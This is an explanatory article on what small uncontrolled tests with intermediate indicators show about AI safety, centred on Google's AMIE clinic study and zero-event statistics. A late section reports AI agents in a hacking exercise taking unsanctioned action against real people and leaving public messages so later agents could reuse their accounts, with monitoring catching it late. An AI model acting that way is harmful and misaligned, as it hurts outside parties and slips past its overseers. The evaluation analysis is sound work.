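# What small uncontrolled tests with intermediate indicators can show about the safety of AI systems

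## What does it mean to test an AI system in one group with intermediate indicators?

In a single-arm test, every participant uses the system under study, with no comparison group. The name comes from medicine, where each group of patients in a trial is called an "arm". Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) run many such tests. They let dozens or hundreds of people use a new system, or send a model a few hundred prompts, and count what goes wrong. Because harm is rare and often comes to light only weeks later, they mostly count intermediate indicators instead, such as conversations that a supervisor had to interrupt, requests that the model refused, or answers that a grader marked as dangerous. Whether a good count supports calling the system safe depends on several separate arguments, and most of the terms for them come from clinical trials.

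### The terms

According to *Designing Single-Arm Clinical Trials* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025), single-arm trials are typically open-label, meaning everyone involved knows which treatment the patients get. An office worker runs such a trial by giving a new headache remedy to every colleague with a headache and asking an hour later how they feel. An AI example is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), in which every patient chatted with Google's diagnostic system AMIE before a clinic visit, while a physician watched the chat.

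Many headaches fade on their own, so the office worker will hear of recoveries whether or not the remedy works. A comparison group, or control group, is made up of people who go without the thing under test, or use something else, so that the testers can see what would have happened without it. Here it would be colleagues who took nothing; for a medical chatbot it might be patients who answered a nurse's questions instead. According to the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the American drug regulator, the one major purpose of control groups is to separate outcomes that the treatment caused from outcomes with other causes, such as the natural course of a disease or the expectations of patients and observers. Testers sometimes use an external control, which is a group taken from other data, such as the records of past patients or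 the accident figures of human drivers.

The final outcome is the harm or benefit that people care about. In medicine, it concerns how a person "feels, functions or survives", according to the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the US FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group. Examples include a stroke, or the death of a patient whose heart attack a chatbot mistook for indigestion.

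An intermediate indicator is something testers measure because they think it is linked to a harm, although it is not the harm itself. Blood pressure is the usual example, because people with high readings have more strokes. In tests of AI, a common indicator is the safety stop, in which a human supervisor interrupts a session under criteria fixed in advance.

A surrogate endpoint is an intermediate indicator used in place of the final outcome to judge an intervention. Blood pressure becomes a surrogate when a regulator approves a drug because it lowers blood pressure, without waiting to count strokes. Safety stops become a surrogate when a reader takes their absence to mean that the chatbot would not hurt anyone. Only the conclusion drawn from the measurement changes. The HTA Glossary's *surrogate endpoint* entry, written for people who assess health technologies, likewise notes that an intermediate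 outcome can become a surrogate but that the terms are not synonyms. However, *A framework for the definition and interpretation of the use of surrogate endpoints in interventional trials* reports that patients and health technology assessors seemed more willing than clinicians and regulators to call an intermediate outcome a surrogate.

Part of that disagreement is reasonable, because some intermediate measures matter in themselves. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group gives the example of exercise tolerance in heart failure. A patient who can climb the stairs again has benefited even if she doesn't live longer. It is hard to say the same of a refused prompt or a chat that no supervisor interrupted. Their value as evidence of safety depends entirely on how strongly they are connected with harm.

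### From a clean test to "this system is safe"

Suppose a clinic lets 100 patients talk to a chatbot while a doctor looks on, and the doctor never steps in. Four inferences lie between that record and the claim that the chatbot is safe:

1. from the sample to a rate: how often would a doctor step in over many thousands of such conversations?
2. from what happened to what the system caused: was it the chatbot that kept the patients out of trouble?
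3. from the indicator to harm: does a conversation without a stop mean a patient who comes to no harm?
4. from test conditions to conditions of use: would the same hold for other patients, in other places, with no doctor looking on?

These questions correspond closely to statistical conclusion, internal, construct and external validity, the four kinds of validity that the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell set out in 2002. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the scheme to AI. It deals with randomised trials, but the same questions apply to a test with one group, which provides less evidence for answering them.

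A small test can miss rare failures by chance, even if the clinic recruits the right patients and watches for the right thing. If one conversation in a hundred goes badly wrong, a test of 100 conversations has a better than one-in-three chance of including none of the bad ones, and the clinic wouldn't know it had been lucky.

Testing more patients would not show whether the chatbot caused the outcomes. If the patients stayed safe, the reason may be that the receptionist sent everyone with chest pain to the emergency room before they used the chatbot, or that the doctor who saw them afterwards corrected its bad advice. The chatbot could also be blamed for harm it did not cause, because some patients get worse in the weeks after any visit. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the chatbot added to their number. The FDA allows exceptions when the course of an illness is so predictable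 that past patients can serve as the comparison, but it describes such cases as unusual.

In some AI tests, causation is easy to establish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three things that a safety evaluation must establish: enough data, test inputs that represent real use, and good behaviour that extends beyond the particular prompts tried. She is writing about red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, and she does not list causation. That seems fair when the question is only what the model produced. If a model prints instructions for making a poison, the text clearly came from the model. Causation still has to be shown if the question is whether the text made a poisoning more likely, given what the same person could have found in a library.

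An intermediate indicator is a poor guide to harm when testers choose the wrong one or measure it badly. If a chatbot calmly and fluently tells a patient that a dangerous symptom is nothing to worry about, the supervising doctor may see no reason to interrupt, particularly if the doctor sees only the chat and the patient has left something out. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models, and object to treating measures such as refusal rates as if they were real-world outcomes. They point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

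If the stops, the graders' assessments and the patients' own ratings all look good, that may be stronger evidence than any one of them alone. But *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that several indicators can agree because they share the same bias or measurement convention, and that their agreement helps only if there is a substantive account of why they capture the property in question. For example, if patients and supervisors both trust fluent answers, both will approve of a fluent mistake. An indicator can properly stand in for harm only under stricter conditions than most people expect, because even if the two are generally correlated, a new system may change one without changing the other.

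The test's results may not hold after release, when the users and conditions will be different. The clinic's patients volunteered, and a doctor was on hand. After release, people will use the chatbot at two in the morning, in a second language, or to ask about a child. Kaur explains that if the inputs that trigger harm are nearly absent from the test but common in use, a perfect test score puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use. Any limit requires a further assumption about how the two sets of inputs are related. She also compared two well-known sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. She cautions that this is weaker evidence against the test prompts than it may seem, because the collection holds ordinary use, and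 prompts written to imitate attackers may be close to what attackers type.

Each of these inferences can fail while the other three hold, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Going from 100 conversations to 10,000 greatly reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but if the supervisors overlook the same sort of error every time, the result is a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes the parallel point that a well-run randomised trial with a badly chosen outcome gives a credible answer to the wrong question.

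### What a test report may claim

Reports on such tests use words like "feasible", "safe" and "no adverse events" close together, and a reader can slide from one to the next without noticing. The claims differ a good deal in what they require. In rising order of strength:

1. *It was feasible to run.* People agreed to take part, the software worked, and the staff could fit it into their day. The record of the test is all the evidence this needs.
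2. *No problem was seen.* This is still only a statement about the record, though a less solid one than it looks, because its worth depends on who was looking and what they were able to notice. A test with no observers would also report no problems.
3. *The rate lies below a bound.* Here the report goes beyond the record, from the sample to a rate. A clean test of any size supports some bound, and Kaur calculates that 520 harmless answers out of 520 put the rate below 0.57 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But the bound applies to whatever the testers counted, under the conditions in which they counted it.
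4. *The system is no worse than the alternative.* This takes a comparison group, a margin that says how much worse would still be acceptable, and a test sharp enough to have exposed a worse system. The FDA insists on the last of these for drugs: a finding of "no worse than the standard treatment" shows that a drug works only if the trial could have told effective treatments from ineffective ones.
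5. *The system is safe in general use.* All four inferences have to hold, and somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable, which no test can do.

The order follows the evidence each claim usually needs and is not strictly logical. For example, a chatbot can be no worse than the alternative and still be dangerous if the alternative is bad enough.

Wording matters most when distinguishing the second claim from the third. Yu and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on the share of answers that pass or fail. They recommend calling this figure an "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" rather than a "probability", which sounds like a forecast about the world outside the test.

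*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a fill-in-the-blank sentence that is useful for checking the fourth claim. It runs roughly: in this population, access to this AI system caused a change of this size in this outcome, compared with this alternative, over this period, and anything wider needs more evidence. Researchers who run a single-arm test have nothing to write after "compared with" unless they bring in an external control and defend it.

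### Why developers run such tests anyway

There are decent reasons to run a small test with one group, some better than others, even though all this can make it look like a poor use of money.

The most obvious reason to test in one group is cost. A comparison group requires more participants, and in a medical setting a physician may need to watch each conversation live. Brodeur and colleagues planned to stop at 100 completed conversations because the clinic's patient volume allowed it and because that number matched their earlier studies with actors. They did not base the number on the rarity of any harm they hoped to rule out. This is normal for a feasibility study, but it is a reason to be careful with the safety results.

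The medical literature on single-arm trials often discusses ethics. Yao and colleagues observe that a single-arm trial gives every participant a treatment that may help, which matters a great deal when the disease is deadly and nothing else works. This argument applies only partly to AI. A patient who talks to a nurse instead of a chatbot has usually lost nothing, so there is seldom an ethical objection to a comparison group. A small first test is still ethically preferable, because it is wrong to expose thousands of people to a system that nobody has yet tried on fifty.

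A small trial is also faster. Brodeur and colleagues collected their data from April to November 2025, using the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published in March 2026. A larger trial with months of follow-up would have taken longer, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that AI systems change faster than the usual timetable of experiments. Developers can fairly say that by the time a large trial reports its results, the product it tested might no longer exist. But if the model changes within months, someone also has to argue afresh that the small trial's result applies to the new version.

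The best reason to run an early test is that it serves a different purpose from a trial meant to settle whether a system is safe. It shows whether real people can and will use the system, what they do with it that the designers did not foresee, and whether it fails in some obvious and frequent way. Google Research presented the AMIE study in similar terms, as a first step beyond simulated patients. The IDEAL Collaboration, which works on evaluating new treatments and devices in stages, describes early studies of clinical AI as stepping stones toward large comparative trials. DECIDE-AI, its guideline for reporting these early studies, covers how the system performs when people first use it on a small scale, its safety before wider use, how users and the system work together, and preparation for the larger trial.

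*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, recommends a similar progression. Researchers first check the system on fresh data, then run it silently alongside normal care so that its output affects nobody, then have staff use it in their work, and finally compare it with the alternative. How many of these stages a system needs depends on its purpose, how much harm an error could do, and whether anyone could undo that harm. A single-arm test fits in the middle of this sequence, where it can reveal a serious fault while few people are exposed. If no such fault appears, the developer has grounds to go on to the comparison and some idea of how to design it.

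## What did the AMIE study of 98 patients measure, and what did it leave out?

Google's chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) takes a patient's history and suggests diagnoses. Google ran the 2025 clinic study of it with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The researchers released a preprint in March 2026 and later published the final version in *The Lancet*, which Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) dates to 8 October. Their main safety result was that no supervising physician had to stop a conversation.

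### How the study worked

Each patient had booked what the clinic calls an urgent care visit, which means any visit to a primary care provider for a new complaint, according to MedPath's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, a copy of the study's registry entry. Within the five days before the visit, the patient opened a link on a computer and typed messages to AMIE. The chatbot asked about symptoms and medical history, then offered possible diagnoses and, if the patient wanted them, next steps to raise with the doctor.

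A physician watched every conversation as it happened, over a video call on which the patient shared a screen. Seven internists served as these "AI supervisors". The patient could not see them during the chat, and they had instructions to interrupt it in any of four situations:

1. They had an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
2. The interaction with the AI was causing the patient significant distress.
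3. They saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
4. The patient asked to end the session.

Right after the chat, the supervisor debriefed the patient, answering concerns and correcting any errors AMIE had made. The transcript, a summary and the list of possible diagnoses then went to the patient's doctor, who was never the supervisor. Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis.

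The researchers treated the first ten patients as a pilot, then paused recruitment until they had read the transcripts and were satisfied that the supervision worked. They did not change the protocol afterwards. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations, but replies became slow, so the team switched to the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. The zero count therefore combines results from two versions of the system, each used in about 50 conversations.

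### Why the study has 114, 100 and 98 patients

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the AMIE study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Of these, 114 signed the consent form and started a chat. Seven were excluded because of technical problems on the patient's side or departures from the protocol, five because the system failed, and two because they had a complaint that the study did not cover. That left 100 completed conversations. Two of those patients then missed their appointment, one because her symptoms had cleared up and the other because she was outside Massachusetts and state law did not allow the telehealth visit. The main analysis covers the remaining 98.

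Screening by chart missed the two patients with excluded complaints. Their charts gave an acceptable reason for the visit, but one wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health problem. Removing their conversations from the denominator was reasonable under the protocol, but a chatbot on general release would have had to deal with them.

The researchers excluded patients who were known to be pregnant or had psychiatric complaints, and the clinic's triage had already removed anyone who needed emergency care. According to Syfrah, a site that reproduces the registry's criteria, the study also excluded patients under 18, patients whose records did not list English as a primary language, and visits for follow-up or to establish care. People who had only a phone could not take part because the supervisor needed to see a shared computer screen.

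The patients who remained were fairly young for the clinic. People over 60 made more than half of its urgent care visits, while 51 per cent of the participants were under 50. The sample resembled the clinic's patients more closely in sex and race. The 100 completed conversations correspond to only about 7 per cent of the visits scheduled in those months.

It makes sense to keep the riskiest patients out of a first test, but it means the results don't cover the cases in which a mistake would do the most damage. The researchers acknowledge that AMIE's handling of real-world emergencies remains unstudied, since none of their patients needed emergency care.

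Research on a different product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, gives some reason to worry about those cases. American researchers found that it underrated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies, according to Pulse Today, a British publication for doctors. For instance, it told patients with impending respiratory failure to see someone in a day or two. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes serious concerns about the same product's safeguards for people in a suicidal crisis. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and AMIE may well do better. The Boston study can't show whether it does, because it excluded both kinds of patient.

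### The results with their denominators

| Measure | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stops | 0 of 100 conversations | Supervisor |
| Hallucinations (invented or false statements by the chatbot) | 1 of 98 | Supervisor |
| Clinical clarifications | 5 of 98 | Supervisor |
| Doctor read the transcript before the visit | 44 of 60 completed surveys | Patient's doctor |
| Transcript helped the doctor prepare | 33 of 44 | Patient's doctor |
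| Chat may have changed the doctor's approach | 25 of 44 | Patient's doctor |
| Chat was somewhat harmful | 1 of 44 | Patient's doctor |
| Final diagnosis among AMIE's first seven suggestions | 88 of 98 | Two physicians on the research team |
| Final diagnosis among its first three | 73 of 98 | The same two physicians |
| Final diagnosis in first place | 55 of 98 | The same two physicians |

TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports the hallucination and the five clarifications from the *Lancet* version. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* describes the clarifications as cases where supervisors added missing clinical information.

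In the March preprint, the researchers mentioned only three such remarks. In one, the supervisor corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. In another, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. In the third, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The number of stops was zero in both versions, but the number of smaller interventions apparently rose from three to six. The researchers may have changed their definition or rechecked their notes. Either way, the number of smaller interventions seems to depend a good deal on who is counting and how.

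Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript. Google's report that three-quarters found it helpful is based on the remaining 44, so doctors reported being helped in about a third of all 98 visits. For the 54 visits outside those 44, no doctor known to have read the transcript gave an opinion on harm.

In the one case that a doctor called somewhat harmful, AMIE had listed lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, among the possible diagnoses, and the doctor thought this had made the patient more anxious. About 30 per cent of the 44 answers on harm were neutral. The chat may have changed the doctor's approach in 25 visits, but the survey answers do not show whether the change was for the better. A transcript can prompt a good question, but it can also fix a doctor's attention on the wrong disease, a worry the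 supervisors raised in interviews.

AMIE's diagnostic accuracy looks high, but the 90 per cent figure includes every case in which any of the seven diagnoses on its list was correct. A diagnostic test confirmed the reference diagnosis for only 46 patients. For the other 52 it was presumptive, which often meant that the visiting doctor had judged without further tests, possibly after reading AMIE's list. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers later used to mark it.

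Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Google's own account of the work, report that accuracy tended to be higher when the diagnosis was presumptive, though the difference was not statistically significant. Such a difference would be expected if AMIE had swayed the doctors, but also if simple complaints are easy to diagnose and seldom need a test. Knowing what the ten missed diagnoses were would be more useful for judging safety, because an accuracy score counts a missed cold the same as a missed blood clot in the lung.

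The researchers also asked a panel of physicians to compare AMIE's plans for tests, treatment and follow-up with those of the patients' doctors, without saying which was which. The panel found no significant difference in safety and judged the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. But nobody had acted on AMIE's plans, which the team stored for research and did not show to the patients or their doctors, so the safety rating is only the panel's opinion of written plans. Finding no significant difference among 98 patients also does not show that the plans were equally safe. That would require setting the largest acceptable difference beforehand and testing against it.

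The blinding was imperfect too. Evaluators made a guess about who had written what in 84 per cent of cases, and were right in 59 per cent of all cases. About 70 per cent of their guesses were therefore correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

### Did anyone record harm after the visit?

The AMIE study apparently did not systematically track what happened to patients afterwards. The outcomes in the preprint cover terminated chats, the quality of the dialogue, surveys and interviews, and the quality of diagnoses and plans. They do not include counts of emergency room visits, hospital admissions, delayed treatment or deaths in the following weeks, and press reports on the *Lancet* version do not mention any.

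In the eight-week chart review, three physicians read each patient's later records, including laboratory results, scans and specialists' notes. These records probably contained much of the evidence of any harm from the chat, but the physicians' task was to name the illness. A patient could have the right diagnosis on AMIE's list and still have had a needless scan because of the chat, or have waited too long for care because AMIE made the problem sound minor.

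The researchers checked for later harm only in the two patients who missed their appointments. They looked at the charts and reported that both had later seen their doctor and had come to no harm from missing the visit. The team could have checked the records of the other 98 patients for serious events in a similar way, with little extra work. Without a comparison group, a count of these events would not have shown whether AMIE caused any of them, but the designers of a larger trial could have used it to estimate how many to expect.

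### What a safety stop can register

A problem with AMIE could appear in the results as a safety stop only if it showed in the conversation before the chat ended. The supervisor also had to notice it and think it serious enough to interrupt.

The lymphoma case shows how a supervisor can miss harm. Distress caused by the AI was one of the four grounds for stopping the chat, and the supervisor could see the same list of diagnoses as the patient. The supervisor recorded no harm and didn't stop the chat, perhaps because the patient seemed calm at the time. The doctor at the visit reported the patient's anxiety as a mild harm.

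A stop is even less able to capture what happens after the visit. If AMIE wrongly reassures a patient, that person may do nothing for three weeks and then become seriously ill, long after the supervisor has submitted the form. A stop also can't capture a summary that misleads the doctor, because the doctor receives it after the session ends.

The debrief probably also kept the number of stops down. A supervisor who spotted an error knew they could correct it within minutes, which was a good reason not to interrupt the patient's conversation. This happened with the mistaken surgery date and with the missing advice on when to seek emergency care. Leaving out that advice arguably had "potential for clinical harm", but the supervisor supplied it, and the session was counted as having no stop. This was the right way to handle it for the patient, but it means that zero stops is compatible with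 a fair number of errors that a physician thought worth correcting.

It is also unclear how much the supervisors missed. The pilot review of ten transcripts came closest to checking this. Later, a panel of eight internists graded the conversations. Some of them had been supervisors, but none graded a chat they had supervised. They found that AMIE had taken an inadequate past medical history in two cases and an inadequate medication history in one. However, they were grading quality, not looking for moments when a supervisor should have stopped the chat. To estimate the supervisors' detection rate, the researchers would have needed something like planted errors.

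The absence of safety stops is still good evidence against frequent and obvious failures. The researchers deliberately wrote broad stopping criteria that left room for judgement, and a trained physician was present throughout every chat, which is far more scrutiny than most chatbots get. If AMIE had often upset patients or given plainly dangerous advice, a supervisor would very probably have stopped at least one of the 100 conversations. The evidence is weaker for rarer failures, because zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of around 3 per cent, even if the supervisors missed nothing.

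### Why the result belongs to the supervised system

Before each chat began, the clinic had screened out emergencies and the researchers had applied their exclusions. A physician watched the chat and corrected mistakes straight afterwards. The patient was due to see a doctor within five days, who could examine them and read their full record. If patients came to no harm, any of these steps may have contributed. Libnanews points out that removing the supervising physician would change the conditions that produced the result.

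The supervision may also have changed how the patients behaved. The researchers suggest that knowing a physician was watching probably discouraged patients from challenging AMIE with things they had found on the internet. Such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe, and a person using a chatbot alone at home would not be discouraged from making them in this way.

The improvement in patients' attitudes is hard to attribute to AMIE alone. Their scores on a standard questionnaire about AI rose after the chat and stayed up after the doctor's visit. But they filled in the second questionnaire after a debrief in which a physician answered their questions and corrected AMIE's mistakes, which would probably make most people feel better about AI. Even so, fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy.

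Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam partly respect this limit. They describe the "supervised deployment" of AMIE as feasible and "conversationally safe", which is defensible if it means that no supervisor had to step in under the agreed criteria. They also acknowledge that the study had no controlled comparison and therefore can't support quantitative claims about how AMIE compares with the clinic's usual practice. The preprint adds that the study involved a modest number of patients at a single centre, and that the participants' awareness of being observed may have inflated the ratings.

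Other statements about the study carry fewer qualifications. Google's account ends by calling the work evidence that conversational AI can be safe and helpful in the real world, and that sentence doesn't mention supervision. In the preprint, the researchers call 100 patients an adequate sample for their primary outcomes on safety and feasibility. That seems right for feasibility. Nearly 88 per cent of the people who began a chat completed it, and most of the failures were technical problems that a developer could fix. For safety, 100 patients are enough to count stops but far too few to rule out a rare disaster. The source of these claims also matters, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and its employees helped to run it.

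### Was it a phase 1 trial?

Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who often criticises weak evidence in medicine, objects to the use of the term "phase 1" in the *Lancet* study. In drug development, a phase 1 trial is usually the first test of a drug in people, and its main purpose is to find a dose they can tolerate. In the common "3+3" design, three patients take a low dose. If none of them has a serious reaction, the next three take a higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose. The increases stop once two patients at the same dose have had serious reactions.

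Prasad points out that the AMIE study did no dose-finding of this kind. He also thinks a phase 1 trial of AI is misplaced, because patients already ask chatbots about their health every day, and he compares it to a phase 1 trial of eating oranges. He would call the study uncontrolled and uninformative. He argues that people who believe AI improves care should randomise patients to have it or not and measure an outcome that matters to patients, such as length of hospital stay or deaths within 30 days.

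He gives the best argument for the label himself, which is that a third party could stop a patient from using the AI if it seemed unsafe, and never had to. The researchers also started with ten patients and paused to check the results before continuing, much as a cautious drug trial would. They chose low-risk participants and gave themselves a way to intervene. In a press release quoted by TechTarget, Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a research institute within the hospital, said that such tools must be shown to work safely and acceptably in real care before anyone tests whether they reduce workloads. Phase 1 trials follow similar reasoning. The label might even encourage modesty, since most drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market.

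Prasad argues from everyday use, but the fact that millions of people consult chatbots doesn't show that doing so is harmless. A clinic that sends its patients to a chatbot also takes on a responsibility that it doesn't have for what they look up at home. His preferred outcomes would suit hospital patients better than the patients in this study. Very few people die within a month of seeing a doctor about a non-emergency complaint, so a trial measuring deaths would have to be enormous. Randomised trials with more modest outcomes are possible, and *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes one in China that analysed 2,069 patients, some of whom used a chatbot before seeing a specialist.

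His argument about the label itself is stronger, though. ClinicalTrialsFind's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, another copy of the registry entry, lists the study as observational, with no phase. The lack of dose-finding also matters. The nearest thing to a dose for a medical chatbot is how independently it works. A physician might watch the chat live, read the transcript an hour later, or not check it at all. The AMIE researchers tested the lowest dose and saw no problem serious enough to stop a chat. In a drug trial, researchers would follow that result by giving the next few patients a slightly higher dose. They would not conclude that the full dose was safe.

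## How common could a harm be if a small test found none?

No supervisor stopped a chat in the AMIE study, whose main analysis covered 98 patients. A harmful chatbot could produce the same record by luck. The simplest way to calculate how often this would happen is to assume that every session carries the same risk, that no session affects another, and that observers notice every harmful event. Real tests tend to break all of these assumptions, usually in ways that make a clean result weaker evidence of safety.

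### The formula and the rule of three

Suppose a harmful event happens in a proportion p of sessions. A single session then passes without one with probability 1 − p. For two sessions the probability is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for n sessions it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The same calculation gives the chance of rolling a die four times without getting a six, which is (5/6)⁴, or about 48 per cent. If a harm occurs in 1 per cent of sessions, the chance that 98 sessions include none is 0.99⁹⁸, or about 37 per cent.

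To find out what a clean test does rule out, ask which rates would have made it surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of less than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 98, this comes to 3.0 per cent, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would find no harm.

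The bound can be estimated without a calculator as roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. For smaller groups the rule overstates the bound, giving 30 per cent for ten patients when the exact figure is 26 per cent.

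The bound isn't an estimate of the rate, since a perfectly safe chatbot would produce the same clean record. It also doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3 per cent, because that chance depends on what else is known about the chatbot. Some researchers report a two-sided interval instead, which puts the upper end for 98 sessions at 3.7 per cent, so it helps to check which kind a paper uses.

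A rate of 3 per cent sounds small until it meets the number of people who use a popular product:

| True rate of the event | Chance that 98 sessions show none | Expected events in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 100 |

Whether 30,000 events would be tolerable depends on the event. A company could perhaps accept that many conversations that a supervisor would have cut short, but not that many missed heart attacks. Lowering the bound to one event in a million sessions would take about three million sessions without an event. Similar arithmetic explains why safety claims about driverless cars need so many miles of driving.

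### Events that nobody noticed

Now suppose observers notice only a share s of the harmful events, which is the detection rate. An event enters the record only if it happens and someone notices it, so the chance of a clean record becomes

(1 − ps)ⁿ

A test that finds no harm therefore puts a limit on ps, the rate of *noticed* events. Dividing that limit by s gives the limit on p. If the supervisors in a 98-session test notice half of the harmful events, the limit on p doubles from 3 to about 6 per cent, and the chance of missing a harm with a true rate of 1 per cent rises from 37 to 61 per cent. If they notice one event in ten, the limit is 30 per cent.

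The detection rate, s, differs between harms. It is zero for an injury that appears only after the session, so a clean record puts no upper limit on how common that injury could be, however many sessions the testers add.

Testers can estimate s by planting errors and counting how many the supervisors catch, but a small check gives an uncertain estimate. If supervisors catch eight of ten planted errors, the estimate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent lower bound is 49 per cent. A cautious analyst might divide 3 per cent by 0.49 and report a bound of 6 per cent. This is arguably too cautious, because it assumes that the rate of harm and the detection rate are both near their worst plausible values. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three more generally on these grounds: when analysts combine several such bounds, the result is more pessimistic than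 the 5 per cent level they intended. A fair report would give the bound for a few plausible values of s and explain where those values came from.

### Sessions that resemble one another

The formula treats 98 sessions as 98 separate chances to see a harm. If many of the sessions are alike, the test contains fewer separate chances. For example, if ten sessions use rewordings of one dangerous question, a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the other nine.

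Statisticians often correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions in each cluster and ρ measures how alike those sessions are, from 0 (no more alike than sessions from different clusters) to 1 (identical). Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur shows that with clusters of 25 prompts and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which reduces a benchmark's effective sample size to about 29 per cent of its nominal size.

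The clusters in a clinic might be supervisors, because some people interrupt more readily than others. If seven supervisors each watched 14 of the 98 sessions, and ρ is again 0.1, the design effect is 2.3, the effective sample size is about 43, and the bound rises to nearly 7 per cent. Kaur warns that substituting the effective sample size for the actual one is only a rough guide, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary from cluster to cluster and gives 4.8 per cent on the same assumptions. Both methods show that 3 per cent is too optimistic, but their bounds differ a good deal. Nobody can settle the difference without data on ρ, which test reports rarely contain.

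It can even be unclear what n is. Kaur's example is a safety result Anthropic published for Claude 2. Anthropic ran 328 harmful prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that the model had given a bad answer to four of the prompts. If n is the number of prompts, the rate lies between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But users receive answers, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. About half of the answers to one of the four prompts were bad, so answers to the same prompt were not independent.

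### A count in which the failures did appear

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, recently ran AI agents on a hacking exercise 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, or 8 per cent. If AISI had done only 20 runs at that rate, the chance of seeing no such action would have been about 18 per cent.

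That figure averages over seven quite different models. Nine of the ten affected runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and the other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. At these rates, a test of twenty runs would find no affected runs less than 1 per cent of the time for Mythos 5, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no affected runs in 44, which is still consistent with a combined rate of up to 6.6 per cent.

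The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so one run going wrong made others more likely to. The percentages above are therefore less precise than they look, and twenty runs done a week earlier might easily have shown no harm.

Staff also did not learn of the behaviour until 28 July 2026, three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. That alert led them to only one run, roughly a tenth of those affected. They established the full count by reviewing the records of all 122 runs.

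### How far should a clean result change someone's mind?

An upper bound shows which rates a test makes implausible, but not how strongly the result favours the lower of two particular rates. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the higher rate is true divided by its probability if the lower rate is true. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither rate, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the result favours the lower one.

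In most of her examples the lower rate is half the higher one, such as 1 in 200 against 1 in 100. For those two rates, the probability of a clean test at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate is (0.99/0.995)ⁿ, where n is the number of prompts or sessions. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set called AdvBench, this ratio is 0.073, which cuts the odds on the higher rate almost fourteenfold. With 98 sessions it is 0.61, so a person who began at 50:50 would then give the higher rate a 38 per cent chance. When harm is rarer, a clean result is even weaker evidence, because a model with either rate would usually pass. For 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000, even 520 clean prompts give a ratio of only 0.77.

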